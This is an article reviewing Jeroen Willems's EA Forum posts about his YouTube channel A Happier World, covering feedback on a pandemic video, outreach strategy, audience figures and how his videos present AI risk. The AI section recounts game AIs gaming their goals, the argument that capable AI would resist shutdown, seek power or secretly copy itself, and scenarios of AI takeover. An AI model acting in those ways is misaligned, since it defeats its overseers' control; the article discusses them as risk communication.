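# Jeroen Willems's EA Forum posts on video outreach for effective altruism and AI risk

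## The channel and its first post on the EA Forum

Jeroen Willems is a Belgian video maker who lives in Brussels and runs A Happier World, a YouTube channel about large world problems and ways to address them. Since starting the channel in November 2020, he has used the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, to announce his videos, ask for criticism and, later, ask for money. Members of the movement try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then carry them out. Their causes include malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. On the Forum they publish essays, questions and announcements, and readers vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each a score called karma.

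Willems has been active in the Brussels and Belgian effective altruism groups since 2016, and he says on his Forum profile that hosting and organising there taught him how to explain the movement's ideas. In 2020 he took a master's degree in audiovisual arts, specialising in television, at RITCS, an arts school in Brussels, where he learned to direct, write scripts, film and edit. For his master's project he had to devise a video series and make one episode of it. That episode, on engineered pandemics, became the channel's first video.

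The series has continued to cover a wide range of topics. In *A Happier World YouTube channel promoting EA ideas* (2024), Willems lists global health, poverty, animal welfare, artificial intelligence, pandemics, climate change and moral philosophy among them, and says the videos are meant for people aged 16 to 35 who are interested in science and in improving the lives of others. At first he concentrated on choosing the most important topics and explaining them well and concisely, and he prioritised storytelling only later. He soon had outside support ($24,000, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant list for May 2021), but the pandemic video came before any of that money.

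### The pandemic video on the Forum

Willems shared the video on the Forum sometime between its release in November 2020 and mid-2021, under the title *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?* He had planned to write a longer post about how he made the video and what came of it, but found that this kept him from posting anything. He wrote a few lines instead, offered to answer questions, and invited feedback.

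Two of those lines deal with matters that a maker of videos about pandemics can hardly avoid. One is the information hazard (or "infohazard"), which is true information that can do harm by spreading, for instance by giving someone a better idea of how to build a weapon. Before publishing, Willems discussed the script with a couple of people who had written on the topic. He did not name them or say whether they asked for changes, so it is unclear how much the discussions affected the script. It was still sensible to consult them at the script stage, when changes are easy, because a video is very hard to take back once strangers have copied it.

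Willems had also been posting clips from the video on Twitter to attract viewers. He reported that this had so far had very little effect on views, but he planned to continue.

The post earned 37 karma and six comments, one of them Willems's own reply, which is a good result for the channel. *A Happier World videos and transcripts* collects twelve posts, of which only the one on helping farmed animals without going vegan scored higher, with 40 karma, and five drew no comments. Still, the people who responded to this post are a very small and unusual group. The first commenter was surprised by how much of what they already knew Willems had fit into less than fifteen minutes. Readers like that are well placed to catch mistakes, but much less able to guess what a nineteen-year-old who has never heard of biosecurity would make of the video.

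The sharpest criticism was about accuracy. Nearly eight minutes in, Michael Montague, an expert who appears in the video, calls the argument for extinction from artificial pathogens "profoundly weak". He argues that traits such as transmissibility and lethality belong to complex systems, and that nobody can predict well how an engineered change will turn out. He says record labels cannot tell which song will be a hit until it reaches the market, and that pathogens are even harder to predict. In his view, if one detail is slightly wrong, the disease kills its host too quickly to spread.

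A commenter thought this answer sounded improvised and that the video should have briefly stated the strongest argument against extinction. The commenter pointed out that Montague was describing what designers cannot predict today, and that the video didn't explain how he knew future technology would not make prediction much easier. The commenter also asked why a malicious actor, given enough time, couldn't engineer one pathogen after another until one worked.

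The comparison with record labels supports the commenter's objection. Labels are bad at picking hits, but they release so many songs that some become hits. Montague's side could reply that a flop costs a label some money, whereas each failed attempt at a pathogen takes skilled work, endangers the people doing it and may alert the authorities, which limits the number of attempts. Nobody in the thread made that argument, and Willems did not answer the objection.

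None of this makes the video wrong about pandemics. Willems included a sceptic in a film about how bad the next one could be, which many explainer videos would not have done. But viewers had no way to tell whether the sceptic was right. That may be partly unavoidable, since a detailed rebuttal would have to discuss how pathogen design could become more predictable, which is close to the material an infohazard check is meant to keep out. Still, the narrator could have said in one sentence that the difficulty may not last, without revealing anything hazardous.

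Another commenter, who liked the video a good deal, pointed out that it mentions Al Qaeda's pursuit of bioterrorism without real detail or a clear outside source. The commenter suggested that if there was no time to go into it, Willems could at least cover it in a list of sources to go with the video. He did something similar in January 2023, when A Happier World released an introduction to threats to humanity and the Forum post included a transcript with asterisks marking the sources. He also continued to consult people who know the field. According to his collected comments and replies, when he mentioned on the Forum that he was finishing a video on monitoring wastewater for new diseases, Jeff Kaufman, who works on such monitoring, offered to review it for accuracy.

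The rest of the comment was about whether viewers would follow the video, like it and want to act afterwards. The commenter considered the professional-sounding narrator a clear gain, though he was a little matter-of-fact in places, as if he were selling a product. The commenter found the animated graph comparing an engineered pandemic with a natural one simple and easy to read, as was a graphic on how bioweapons can backfire on the people who use them. Most of all, the commenter liked how much of the video was about solutions, which is not typical of the genre and seemed to the commenter to be in the spirit of effective altruism.

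The video says that the decline in extreme poverty has reversed. The commenter found this too sudden, because many people do not know that poverty had been falling fast. Even if the statement is true, it may mislead viewers who are unaware of the decades of progress, since they will hear only that poverty is getting worse. The commenter also wanted the good news told properly because they thought a large part of the movement's appeal lies in showing that things have been getting better.

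Only one person reported learning anything from the video, and they learned that smallpox, cholera, anthrax and plague had all been turned into weapons in the past.

### Whether to name effective altruism

The first commenter was glad that Willems had not given the video the effective altruism "stamp". They said there should be more discussion of when to advertise the movement publicly and when to simply introduce a problem it cares about. They connected this with "external movement building", which roughly means building support for a cause among people outside effective altruism.

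Willems answered that he had made a longer, unpublished version that mentioned the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund for work on the long-term future, and then briefly pitched effective altruism itself. He said he cut the passage because the video's description already had a link, the pitch added little to the central claims, and it would have made the video longer and less focused. Someone replied that attention spans are short enough and fifteen minutes is plenty.

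This was more an editing decision than a policy of keeping quiet about the movement, but the question behind it matters for nearly everything the channel has published since.

The case for naming effective altruism is that viewers who have been convinced need a way to act. They can respond to a video about meat by changing what they eat, but hardly anyone can do much about engineered pathogens on their own. Effective altruism offers funds to donate to, career advice and local groups, which viewers may not find if they never hear its name.

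*How to improve EA's presence on YouTube*, a Forum post, also argues that the movement could be missing a large source of new members, since more than 2.5 billion people use YouTube every month. It cites the movement's 2024 survey, in which podcasts, TED talks and videos together made up less than 12% of the sources where people had first heard of effective altruism. People they knew, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the rationalist community and written material accounted for most of the rest.

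I would not lean on that figure very hard in this dispute.

The low share may only mean that few people had made such videos. The survey question also cannot measure the influence of a video that doesn't mention effective altruism. Someone who watches the pandemic video, becomes interested in biosecurity and first hears of effective altruism from a friend a year later will truthfully name the friend.

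Willems's reason for leaving out the name "effective altruism" is that a video should stay on its subject. Viewers can weigh an argument about pandemics without having an opinion about a movement, and a pitch at the end can make them suspect that the video only discussed pandemics to promote the movement. The movement's language is another obstacle. In his Forum comments, Willems has guessed that members seldom share Forum posts with friends and family because the posts are full of jargon and not written for outsiders. He has also complained that the movement's many abbreviations become overwhelming. A video that names effective altruism also has to explain it, which takes time away from the pandemic.

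Willems's aims for the channel include getting people to find a career that does good, donate to effective charities and cut back on animal products. Viewers can do all of these without hearing of effective altruism. A video can also direct them to a particular organisation. For example, 80,000 Hours has partnered with YouTube creators who talk a little about it in videos on their own subjects. It tries to choose creators whose audiences resemble the people it wants to reach.

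Willems's link in the description is a compromise that takes up no screen time, but it reaches only viewers who open the description, and he gave no figure for how many did. Cutting the pitch looks like the right decision for a video meant to explain pandemics, but it probably made the video a good deal less effective at bringing people into effective altruism.

### Connecting other video makers

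The first commenter had also heard from many people that effective altruism was underrepresented on video. In July 2021, Willems opened a chat group on Slack for people in the movement who did creative or communications work. He announced it in *EA Creatives and Communicators Slack*. To join, people only had to send him a private message with a sentence of introduction.

Many commenters asked to join, including a camera operator, a motion-graphics artist, a designer at the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, the head of communications at an animal charity, the founder of a charity evaluator in China and a high-school student in Vietnam. Someone who ran operations at an EA organisation asked how to hire people from the group for small jobs, such as making a flyer or editing a recording, and for longer collaborations. A man named Yusuf, who had his own YouTube channel, wanted to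 make video essays about effective altruism. He may well be the Yusuf who later co-hosted the January 2023 video on Willems's channel.

Requests to join *EA Creatives and Communicators* are weak evidence that the group did anything for its members. Willems announced meetups for it in November 2022 and February 2023, and the announcements drew three comments and one comment respectively. On 22 March 2023 the group merged into EA Anywhere, a larger Slack, as part of a wider consolidation of the movement's chat groups. The Forum now marks the old group's page as inactive. EA Anywhere has separate channels for creators, designers, writers, marketers and artists, though Willems has described the writers' channel as not very active. The need for such support remained after the merger. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*, a later Forum list, mentions a WhatsApp group for "EA Youtubers",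 and a commenter on *How to improve EA's presence on YouTube* proposed an incubator to help people start channels.

Willems's other project, a spreadsheet of all the video makers he knew of who shared the movement's values, needed less upkeep. He had made it by February 2022, when he mentioned it in a comment under *A spreadsheet with titles and links for over 1900 YouTube EA videos*. He first shared his spreadsheet as a quick take, the Forum's format for short, informal posts, and then gave it its own post, *EA-aligned video content creators (YouTubers, TikTokkers,...)*, so that people could find it more easily. Readers suggested more names, including the science channel Veritasium for its occasional videos on related themes.

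The list includes people who share EA values even if they do not make videos about EA. This confused at least one reader, who could not tell what to watch on a TikTok account that was mostly about juggling. Willems said he would probably add a column showing who made EA content.

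## How the posts present AI risk and the long-term future

In 2022 and early 2023, A Happier World ran a video series on *What We Owe the Future*, in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues that people should, and can, help those who will live in the distant future. Seven of the twelve videos in Willems's collection seem to belong to the series. Their subjects include the case for helping future people, the life of the abolitionist Benjamin Lay, and what would happen if 99% of humanity vanished. None of the titles mentions AI, but *What is value lock-in?* presents it as one route to a bad future, and *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* presents it as one of three main threats. Willems posted full transcripts of both.

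### Value lock-in, from Confucius to AI

Willems posted the value lock-in video on 27 October 2022. Sarah Emminghaus helped him write the script. The video starts in China about 2,600 years ago, when a long period of war also produced the "hundred schools of thought". Confucians taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers. Legalists thought people were selfish and wanted heavy punishments and a strong state. Mohists thought people should care about others as much as about themselves and do whatever benefited the most people. This closely resembles effective altruism, though Willems doesn't make the comparison himself.

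In 221 BC the Qin, influenced by legalism, conquered China and took strong measures against the other schools. Legalism had apparently won, but the dynasty fell fifteen years later. Confucianism took over, and every later dynasty embraced it until 1912.

A Happier World presents this as an example of value lock-in, which Willems defines as one set of values winning out over others and lasting for a very long time. He then asks why we should trust our own values. We are glad that many values from 50 or 200 years ago did not last, and people in the future will probably find some of ours abhorrent. So far no worldview has won, and he wants it to stay that way.

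This history is a good introduction to the subject for someone who has never thought about the far future. But lock-in often has a stricter meaning, which is that nobody can change the values any more. Confucianism lost its official place in 1912, and the communist government suppressed it after 1949. Legalism's victory lasted fifteen years. Willems's history shows that values can last two thousand years and still fall, which is some reason to think that permanent lock-in is hard.

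In the video, Willems takes three routes to value lock-in from MacAskill (a world government, space colonisation and powerful AI) and calls AI "perhaps the scariest". He explains that AI could so far only do narrow tasks such as playing chess, but that it might one day exceed people at everything. The wrong values could then be locked in, perhaps by the AI "somehow" imposing them on us. He adds that social media algorithms already do this to some degree. The video doesn't explain why AI could make lock-in last, and its argument needs that step. Rulers die and dynasties collapse, but software doesn't age and can make exact copies of itself, so a regime that left the enforcement of its values to an AI might never face a succession crisis.

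Then he admits that he isn't sure any of this would happen and that it sounds a bit ridiculous. That is honest, but viewers who haven't been told how it could happen have little reason to take it seriously.

His remedies are free speech, more open borders, and "ideological charter cities", self-governing communities that try out a set of ideas under their own laws. His model for these is Shenzhen, where China set up a special economic zone in 1979 and average yearly income grew two-hundredfold in forty years. He also wants to protect reason, reflection and empathy, and accepts the paradox that this means locking in some values. These measures would help keep human schools of thought in competition, but they would do little about the route he finds scariest, because people cannot move away from an AI that controls every country.

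The post received 23 karma, the most in the series, and two comments. One praised the set, the script and Willems's decision to appear on camera, and the other was a thank-you.

### The AI passage in the video on the biggest threats

Happier World's video *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* followed on 31 January 2023. It begins with asteroids and ends with war between great powers, but AI takes up about two-fifths of the script, more than nuclear war and pandemics combined. The speaker in the AI passage mentions a personal channel called Leveller, so it is probably Yusuf, one of the two co-hosts, rather than Willems.

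The speaker starts with two examples from games. The programmer Tom Murphy built an AI to score points in old Nintendo games, and it paused Tetris when it was about to lose. Another AI, in a boat-racing game, found that it could collect points forever by circling over bonus items without finishing the race. In both cases the software was competent, but its designers had given it the wrong goal. The speaker uses these examples to introduce the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that AI systems do what we want. This is the best part of the passage, because people can see what went wrong without having to believe anything about the future.

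The speaker turns next to social media. Facebook and YouTube use algorithms to maximise clicks and watch time, regardless of whether this radicalises viewers. The parallel works fairly well up to this point. But he then blames these algorithms for more self-harm and suicide among girls since around 2011, more depression, more difficult romance, more polarisation and the rise of extremist parties, with one asterisk for a source at the end of the list. His evidence is mostly that these things happened at the same time.

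In this example, a company that sells advertising wants watch time and gets it, whereas the developers of the boat race game got something they didn't want. Willems doesn't mention this difference. The problem is largely a conflict between the company and its users, which a better-specified algorithm would not settle. Polarisation also fits poorly with the October video, where Willems treated the same algorithms as an early case of AI imposing values on us, because a society that is splitting into hostile camps is moving away from a single set of values.

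The speaker argues that AI will become more general, citing DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of April 2022, and Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. He also cites forecasts of a weakly general AI by 2027 and a general one around 2040 from Metaculus, a website where hundreds of people predict events. He refers to 2022 as "this year", so the script was already somewhat old when the video came out. His examples now look modest, and the 2027 forecast no longer seems bold, because by late 2026 general-purpose models were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and had proved theorems open for decades.

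The speaker then takes the argument's biggest step, claiming that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to avoid being shut off and to gain power, because both help with whatever task it has. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is a serious argument, and it usefully explains why a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or wanting to live. But "any" is too strong, since the boat-racing AI had no representation of being turned off. The speaker also describes a machine that secretly copies itself online, but he mostly assumes, without explaining why, that future systems will make the long-range plans about the world that this would require.

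People who take the danger seriously disagree about this step. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, divides it into three claims: the AI has its own goals, the goals conflict with ours, and they lead it to take as many resources as it can. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Robins thinks the first claim is almost certain under current training methods, but gives a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to conquer the universe.

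The speaker imagines an AI that is told to eliminate cancer and kills all humans, and another that is told to grow a company and seizes the earth's resources. Many newcomers will also ask why something so clever would misunderstand a simple instruction. The standard answer is that the AI might understand the instruction and still pursue something else, because training gave it a different goal. The speaker comes close to this when he says that rules cannot contain something much smarter than the people who write them, but he never answers the question directly.

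The probabilities come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, which partly explains why AI gets so much of the script. In the passage on nuclear war, the presenters warn that Ord is just one person. They add crowd forecasts from Metaculus, such as a 10% chance of full-blown nuclear war before 2070, and say that crowds are on average more accurate than any one expert. For AI, they use Metaculus only for the arrival date. On the risk itself, they say that many experts put it much higher than Ord does, some at "50% or more", but they don't name any of these experts.

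Some experts did hold such views. But *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist in a tournament held from June to October 2022 put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%. This doesn't refute Ord, because the specialists worked on several kinds of risk and extinction is narrower than his "existential catastrophe". The results also came out too late to be included in the video. Still, they make the speaker's remark that only "a small portion of expert opinion" expects things to be fine look overconfident.

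His argument that disagreement among experts is itself a reason for caution is stronger. At the end of the video, the presenters make the same point about all the threats together, saying that even if the total risk were only 1 in 100, nobody would board a plane with those odds. That is a good reason to care about the risk, but it leaves open whether viewers can do anything about it, and the video offers little on that question for AI. The speaker says that fewer than a thousand people work on AI safety and that the field needs many more. He recommends Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and Rob Miles's YouTube channel. The closing advice, for every threat, is to push for sensible long-term policies or look for work on the 80,000 Hours job board. The pandemic part offers much more, including wastewater monitoring, better protective suits and ultraviolet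 lamps that kill airborne viruses.

The speaker concedes that all this may sound like "crazy talk" and says he doesn't blame anyone for being sceptical. He also expects both channels to make more videos on AI. None of the video announcements Willems has since posted on the Forum has AI in its title.

The post received 17 karma and one comment, which only announced that a transcript was available. Readers had criticized the pandemic video in useful detail, but nobody on the Forum examined the AI argument. Low scores were normal for this kind of post. *Video*, the Forum's index of posts about video, shows 12 karma for an animation posted three weeks earlier by Rational Animations, another channel on these subjects. A post about a longtermist video by the much larger channel Kurzgesagt had 150.

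### What Willems thinks about AI

Willems's own comments are more tentative than the video. He wrote on the Forum that he finds the movement's shift towards AI justified. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, he said he could imagine a case for the AI company Anthropic having high expected value, but worried that it might make a catastrophe more likely by joining the race to build human-level AI. He thinks people who want to do good should look for actions with a large expected benefit and little potential for harm.

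He applied the same reasoning to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy and builds training environments and benchmarks for AI agents. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The day after they announced the company in April 2025, Willems wrote in a quick take that he feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with links to effective altruism start a company that ends up speeding up AI. He had already asked the founders on X for a detailed defence of their plan and suggested an open debate on the Forum. He said he lacked the energy and probably the expertise to take it further, asked others how to engage the founders constructively, and wondered whether he was overreacting.

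An Anthropic employee rejected the comparison, writing that Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize made hardly any claim to altruistic motives. Willems agreed that this distinction was important. It arguably strengthens his worry about Mechanize, but it weakens his plan, because an appeal to shared altruistic aims works only on people who have them.

A commenter called joko asked which concerns the founders could have missed and what more discussion would change, since Barnett had been one of the most active people in the Forum's AI safety debates and the founders had explained their disagreements at length. Willems called this a fair point, but asked what tool people had other than their voice. He could see how Barnett had reached his views, but was puzzled by the confidence needed to act on them. He asked why the founders wouldn't "err on the side of caution"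 when so much might be at stake. He suggested that people could encourage them to take moral uncertainty seriously instead of trying to change their morals.

This repeats the video's argument about disagreeing experts, this time to people who knew the subject. It is a strong argument against someone who admits to being unsure, but a weaker one against the founders, who could answer that delay does harm too if automation would bring the abundance they hope for. The founders also disagreed about timing. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed to a podcast in which two of them put human-level AI decades away.

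The founders published an answer to their critics seven months later, though nothing suggests that Willems prompted it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, so they address a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Someone else copied the essay to the Forum, which gave readers there roughly the document Willems had asked for.

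### Newcomers, specialists and "p(doom)"

The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Willems wrote on LessWrong that he had tried to read it as a layperson would, which he said was hard, and thought it did a really great job. He also thought its length suited people new to the topic, who will think of counterarguments as they read.

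Buck Shlegeris (2025), a specialist, reached a similar judgement in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was not persuaded by the book's thesis and thought the last part was pretty bad, but he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. Transformer's *Book Review* disagreed about the prose, calling the book "such a chore to read". All three were guessing how the book would strike other people, and someone who has spent years with these arguments can't easily forget them. The simplest check would be to give a few chapters to people who have never heard of alignment and ask them what they understood.

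Willems judged *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, in much the same way. He thought real progress would probably be slower, but considered the scenario a net positive as long as readers understood the dangers and found the events believable enough. That standard is reasonable for getting attention but risky, because readers who remember the date may stop listening if it passes without the events described.

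The clearest evidence of how hard this subject is to explain comes from an exchange under Robins's June 2025 post, in which Willems himself misunderstood. Robins had cited a study in which sceptical forecasters put the risk from AI at 0.12%. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who had taken part, replied that people misread the study because it had asked only about literal extinction. He wrote that his own p(doom) was 20–30%, but his figure for extinction was below 5%.

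Willems was surprised, because he had thought p(doom) meant extinction. Wildeford explained that it also covers futures in which people survive but lose power over what happens, possibly while living nice lives. He described this group of outcomes as "pretty big".

Willems then checked the study and found that Wildeford had described it too narrowly. The study's question covered both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. Willems also noticed that the researchers had looked for forecasters who were sceptical about AI, so the 0.12% doesn't represent superforecasters in general. He was right on both points, but Wildeford's main objection still holds, because a world in which an AI rules over eight billion living people would not count as a catastrophe under the study's definition.

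In the same comment, Willems admitted that he had never taken seriously the part of the definition of existential risk that covers lost potential. He had assumed that losing control of AI would kill everyone, which he said was probably naive. Lukas Finnveden replied that people could well survive a takeover, because an AI with total power could easily keep more than a million of them alive and might do so if it cared about them even slightly. Humanity would still have lost most of its potential, which meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Finnveden considered this outcome more likely than extinction if misaligned AI takes over.

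Willems's misunderstanding is odd because his own channel had explained the wider meaning two and a half years earlier. Near the start of the threats video, the presenters define an existential catastrophe as something that wipes out humanity or destroys its long-term potential, and give "a future dystopia" as an example. The value lock-in video is almost entirely about that kind of outcome. But the most vivid disaster in the AI passage is a machine that cures cancer by killing everyone. A viewer who hears shortly afterwards that the risk is 1 in 10 will very likely take it as a 1 in 10 chance that everybody dies.

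Forecasters give much lower probabilities for extinction than for catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe, and the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. Specialists also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. Robins would be content to live under an AI that controlled humanity and treated it well, while Wildeford would count that as doom. A presenter who quotes a probability in a video can say in the same sentence whether it includes futures in which people survive.

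## The argument for video and the channel's audience figures

On 3 April 2024, Willems gave his fullest argument for making these videos, in a post that asked readers to fund another year of the channel. It goes roughly like this:

1. YouTube is a place where a great many people listen to other people's views.
2. Ideas from effective altruism are a tiny fraction of what they hear there, so there is an untapped audience.
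3. Comparable explainer channels have become very large. Willems looks up to Kurzgesagt, which had nearly 20 million subscribers, and also names TED-Ed, Vox, Johnny Harris and Cleo Abram. He cites Rational Animations to show that things can change quickly for a small channel.
4. Even a fraction of that reach could do a lot of good, for example by convincing dozens of people to pursue high-impact careers.

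He adds that he has the skills to help reach this audience. Without that claim, his argument would show only that somebody should make such videos.

A shortage of videos on a subject doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube's large audience would watch more of them, since low demand could explain the shortage. Demand seems to depend heavily on the topic. In 2026, the top three search results for "AI extinction risk" had over ten million views each, while even the most popular videos about effective altruism itself had fewer than a million. At least nineteen AI safety channels had more than 10,000 subscribers, compared with roughly six that covered a wide range of the movement's other topics. This is mildly encouraging for Willems, who mostly makes videos about problems such as lead poisoning and pandemics and seldom about the movement.

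Willems's argument relies mostly on the comparison with famous channels, which is its weakest part. Kurzgesagt and the others are on the list because they succeeded. Many other channels had a capable maker and a good subject but never became well known enough to be mentioned in a funding post. Some of the famous channels also started from a very different position than Willems, who writes, hosts, films and edits by himself. Vox is a news company, TED-Ed belongs to TED, and Harris and Abram both made videos for Vox before they went independent.

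He sees part of this problem. He calls the channel a form of hits-based giving, in which funders back projects that will probably achieve little because a rare success could make up for the rest. He admits that it has likely not been very cost-effective so far and that another year might not change that. But he argues for patience because many successful YouTubers made videos for years before attracting many viewers. This argument has the same flaw as the list of famous channels, because it leaves out everyone who made videos for years and then gave up. A funder would want to know how often a channel with a few thousand views per video after three years goes on to become large. Willems offers no estimate, and says he finds it difficult to decide how many more years would be worth the effort.

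The argument could hold even if the chance of success is low, because the result he hopes for is modest. One per cent of Kurzgesagt's subscribers would be 200,000 people, and if one in 5,000 of them changed careers, that would be forty career changes. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate, but there are anecdotes. One Forum user first heard of effective altruism in a video by Alex O'Connor, a YouTuber they already followed, and another says the French community exists in good part because of two YouTubers from outside the movement.

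These stories support winning over established creators at least as much as they support starting a new channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some AI safety groups have approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers. One of the groups, the British nonprofit ControlAI, had just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos and said that working with creators had expanded its reach. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, found sponsoring other people's channels not very cost-effective and put more work into its own videos.

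Willems gave a further reason for video in passing, in the comments on Cheng's *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), a post by the site's interim lead. Another commenter found it strange that people share so little Forum writing elsewhere, and blamed the lack of pictures and prompts to share. Willems instead blamed the jargon and the narrow intended readership, though he thought pictures and prompts could help. He compared Forum posts to academic papers, which people send to someone they expect to be interested but don't post on social media.

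Sarah Cheng broadly agreed, though she said user interviews had revealed a surprising amount of sharing, and that many people visit the Forum only when someone sends them a link. Her team had already added a share button and let authors choose a preview image, but as far as she knew, neither had made much difference. This fits Willems's explanation better than the commenter's. His explanation is a fair reason to put the movement's ideas into some other form, but that form could also be a plainly written article.

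### The audience figures

By April 2024, Willems had made 14 long-form videos, which had between 1,000 and 13,000 views each, and 26 short ones for TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. For the two previous years he gives these figures:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Views gained | 29,904 | 39,795 |
| Subscribers gained | 432 | 1,776 |
| Average view duration | 2:19 | 3:35 |

Views rose by a third and new subscribers rose fourfold. Willems warns against reading much into either figure because he sometimes advertised his videos, which raises both but means nothing if the people it brings in don't watch. He puts more trust in average view duration, the mean time a viewer spends on a video. It rose by more than half, to about 31% of his average video length of 11 minutes and 40 seconds.

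That is probably a real improvement, but part of it may come from the videos being longer. Willems's transcripts for the series on *What We Owe the Future* mostly take three to five minutes to read. In 2023 he also released the videos on threats to humanity, sentientism (the view that all beings able to feel deserve moral concern) and lead poisoning, whose transcripts take nine to eighteen minutes. Someone who stops a third of the way through a video has watched for more time if the video is longer. The share of each video that people watched would be a better measure, but Willems gives no yearly figures for it.

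Two other numbers in the post need checking. The calculations that follow are not Willems's own.

Willems writes that since April 2021 he has produced about 2.4 long-form videos and 1.4 short ones per month, but he almost certainly meant months per video. At 2.4 per month, he would have made about 86 long videos in three years, and he had made 14. Thirty-six months divided by 14 long videos is 2.6, close to his 2.4, and divided by 26 short ones it is 1.4. Elsewhere in the same post he describes his record as less than one video every two months and hopes to reach one a month, a goal he would already have exceeded at the stated rate. The slip makes him look about six times as fast at making long videos as he was, in a passage where he is trying to be candid about being slow.

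If all 39,795 views in 2023 had lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, they would add up to about 2,380 hours. But Willems reports roughly 300 public watch hours over the past 365 days, about an eighth of that.

Most of the gap probably arises because YouTube excludes viewing time from advertising campaigns and Shorts when it decides whether a channel may earn money, but doesn't exclude those views from its view count. According to Google's help pages for advertisers, the "Views" report in YouTube's statistics combines paid and unpaid views. Willems's 39,795 views could therefore include advertised views that added nothing to his 300 hours. They may also include views of Shorts. If so, and if he calculated the average duration from long videos only, the figure of 2,380 hours is too high to begin with, because hardly anyone spends three and a half minutes on a one-minute clip.

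The figures also cover different periods, as the views are for the calendar year 2023 and the hours are for the year before the post. Willems announced six videos on the Forum in 2023, three of them between 31 January and 9 March. The hours therefore exclude the first weeks of those three, when a new video often gets much of its attention.

His figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed, but they weaken the case for using average view duration to measure the videos alone, because advertising affects it too. Google counts a view from an advertisement in YouTube's listings as soon as the viewer clicks the thumbnail and the video's page loads, even if they leave seconds later. If Willems bought fewer such views in 2023, or his advertisements reached better-matched viewers, the average would have risen without any change in the videos.

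According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube creators can now separate paid from unpaid viewing in their main engagement statistics. YouTube also said that advertising a video doesn't affect how its algorithm recommends it to others. If so, Willems's advertising could bring him individual viewers, but it couldn't start the kind of growth he was hoping for.

He wanted the watch hours partly for income. The first level of YouTube's earnings programme, which lets viewers support a channel with payments, requires 3,000 public watch hours in a year, ten times what he had. It also requires 500 subscribers, which he had passed, and three public uploads in the last 90 days. At his average pace, he would only just have met the upload requirement by counting both long and short videos. At 3 minutes and 35 seconds per view, 3,000 hours takes about 50,000 qualifying views. If he made around five long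 videos a year, each would need roughly 10,000 qualifying views, and his most successful video had 13,000 views of all kinds since its release. Making twelve a year would lower that to about 4,200 each, which is still a lot for this channel but much more realistic. Older videos would supply some of the views in either case.

In 2024, a channel needed 4,000 hours of watch time to receive a share of advertising revenue. YouTube is doubling that to 8,000 for new applicants in 2027, but it is not changing the requirements for payments from viewers.

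### Storytelling and speed

By 2024 Willems had moved from concise explanations of the most important topics to videos on any interesting topic related to effective altruism, using storytelling and strong images. His example is his December 2023 video on lead poisoning, which he says received the most positive feedback of anything he had made. On the Forum it got 37 karma, the same as the pandemic video. Austin Chen commented on the fundraising page that he had watched a good part of the lead poisoning video and found it well-produced and informative, although he doesn't watch many videos.

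Willems also planned to make more videos, since each one is another chance for the algorithm to pick up the channel. While he worked alone, he would keep them to five to ten minutes and film as much as possible on camera, because animation takes a lot of time. He had planned to spend most of his expense budget on freelancers, starting with someone with experience in film or television production and project management. He would then look for researchers and writers, because he was confident that plenty of people could do that work faster than he could.

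These plans conflict. A good story with real footage needs locations, interviews and a longer search for material. Willems said in a Forum reply that the lead poisoning video and the one he was then making, on monitoring wastewater for diseases, had both turned out far more ambitious than he expected. Shorter videos are quicker to make, but they bring in fewer watch hours per viewer unless people watch a much larger share of them.

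The reply was to Jamie Harris, who has also answered questions on the Forum about what the EA Infrastructure Fund supports. Harris thought the slow release of videos looked like a significant bottleneck, and was slightly surprised that they took so long, while admitting to never having made anything as polished. He suggested:

- hiring freelancers
- editing less thoroughly
- asking volunteers or collaborators to help write scripts
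- using language models more in the writing
- making interviews, readings of articles and other formats that are quick to produce
- setting aggressive targets and working out the details along the way

Willems agreed that output was "definitely the biggest bottleneck" and said he was already working on the first four suggestions. He was hesitant about interviews and readings. He said he had tried aggressive targets many times and they had never really worked out.

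Willems's hesitation about interviews is understandable, since recorded conversations may not appeal to the same viewers as scripted explainers. But he had interviewed the philosopher Peter Singer for the sentientism video, and Singer had shared two of his earlier videos on social media. With little extra work, Willems could have released more of that interview as a separate video to see whether his audience wanted it.

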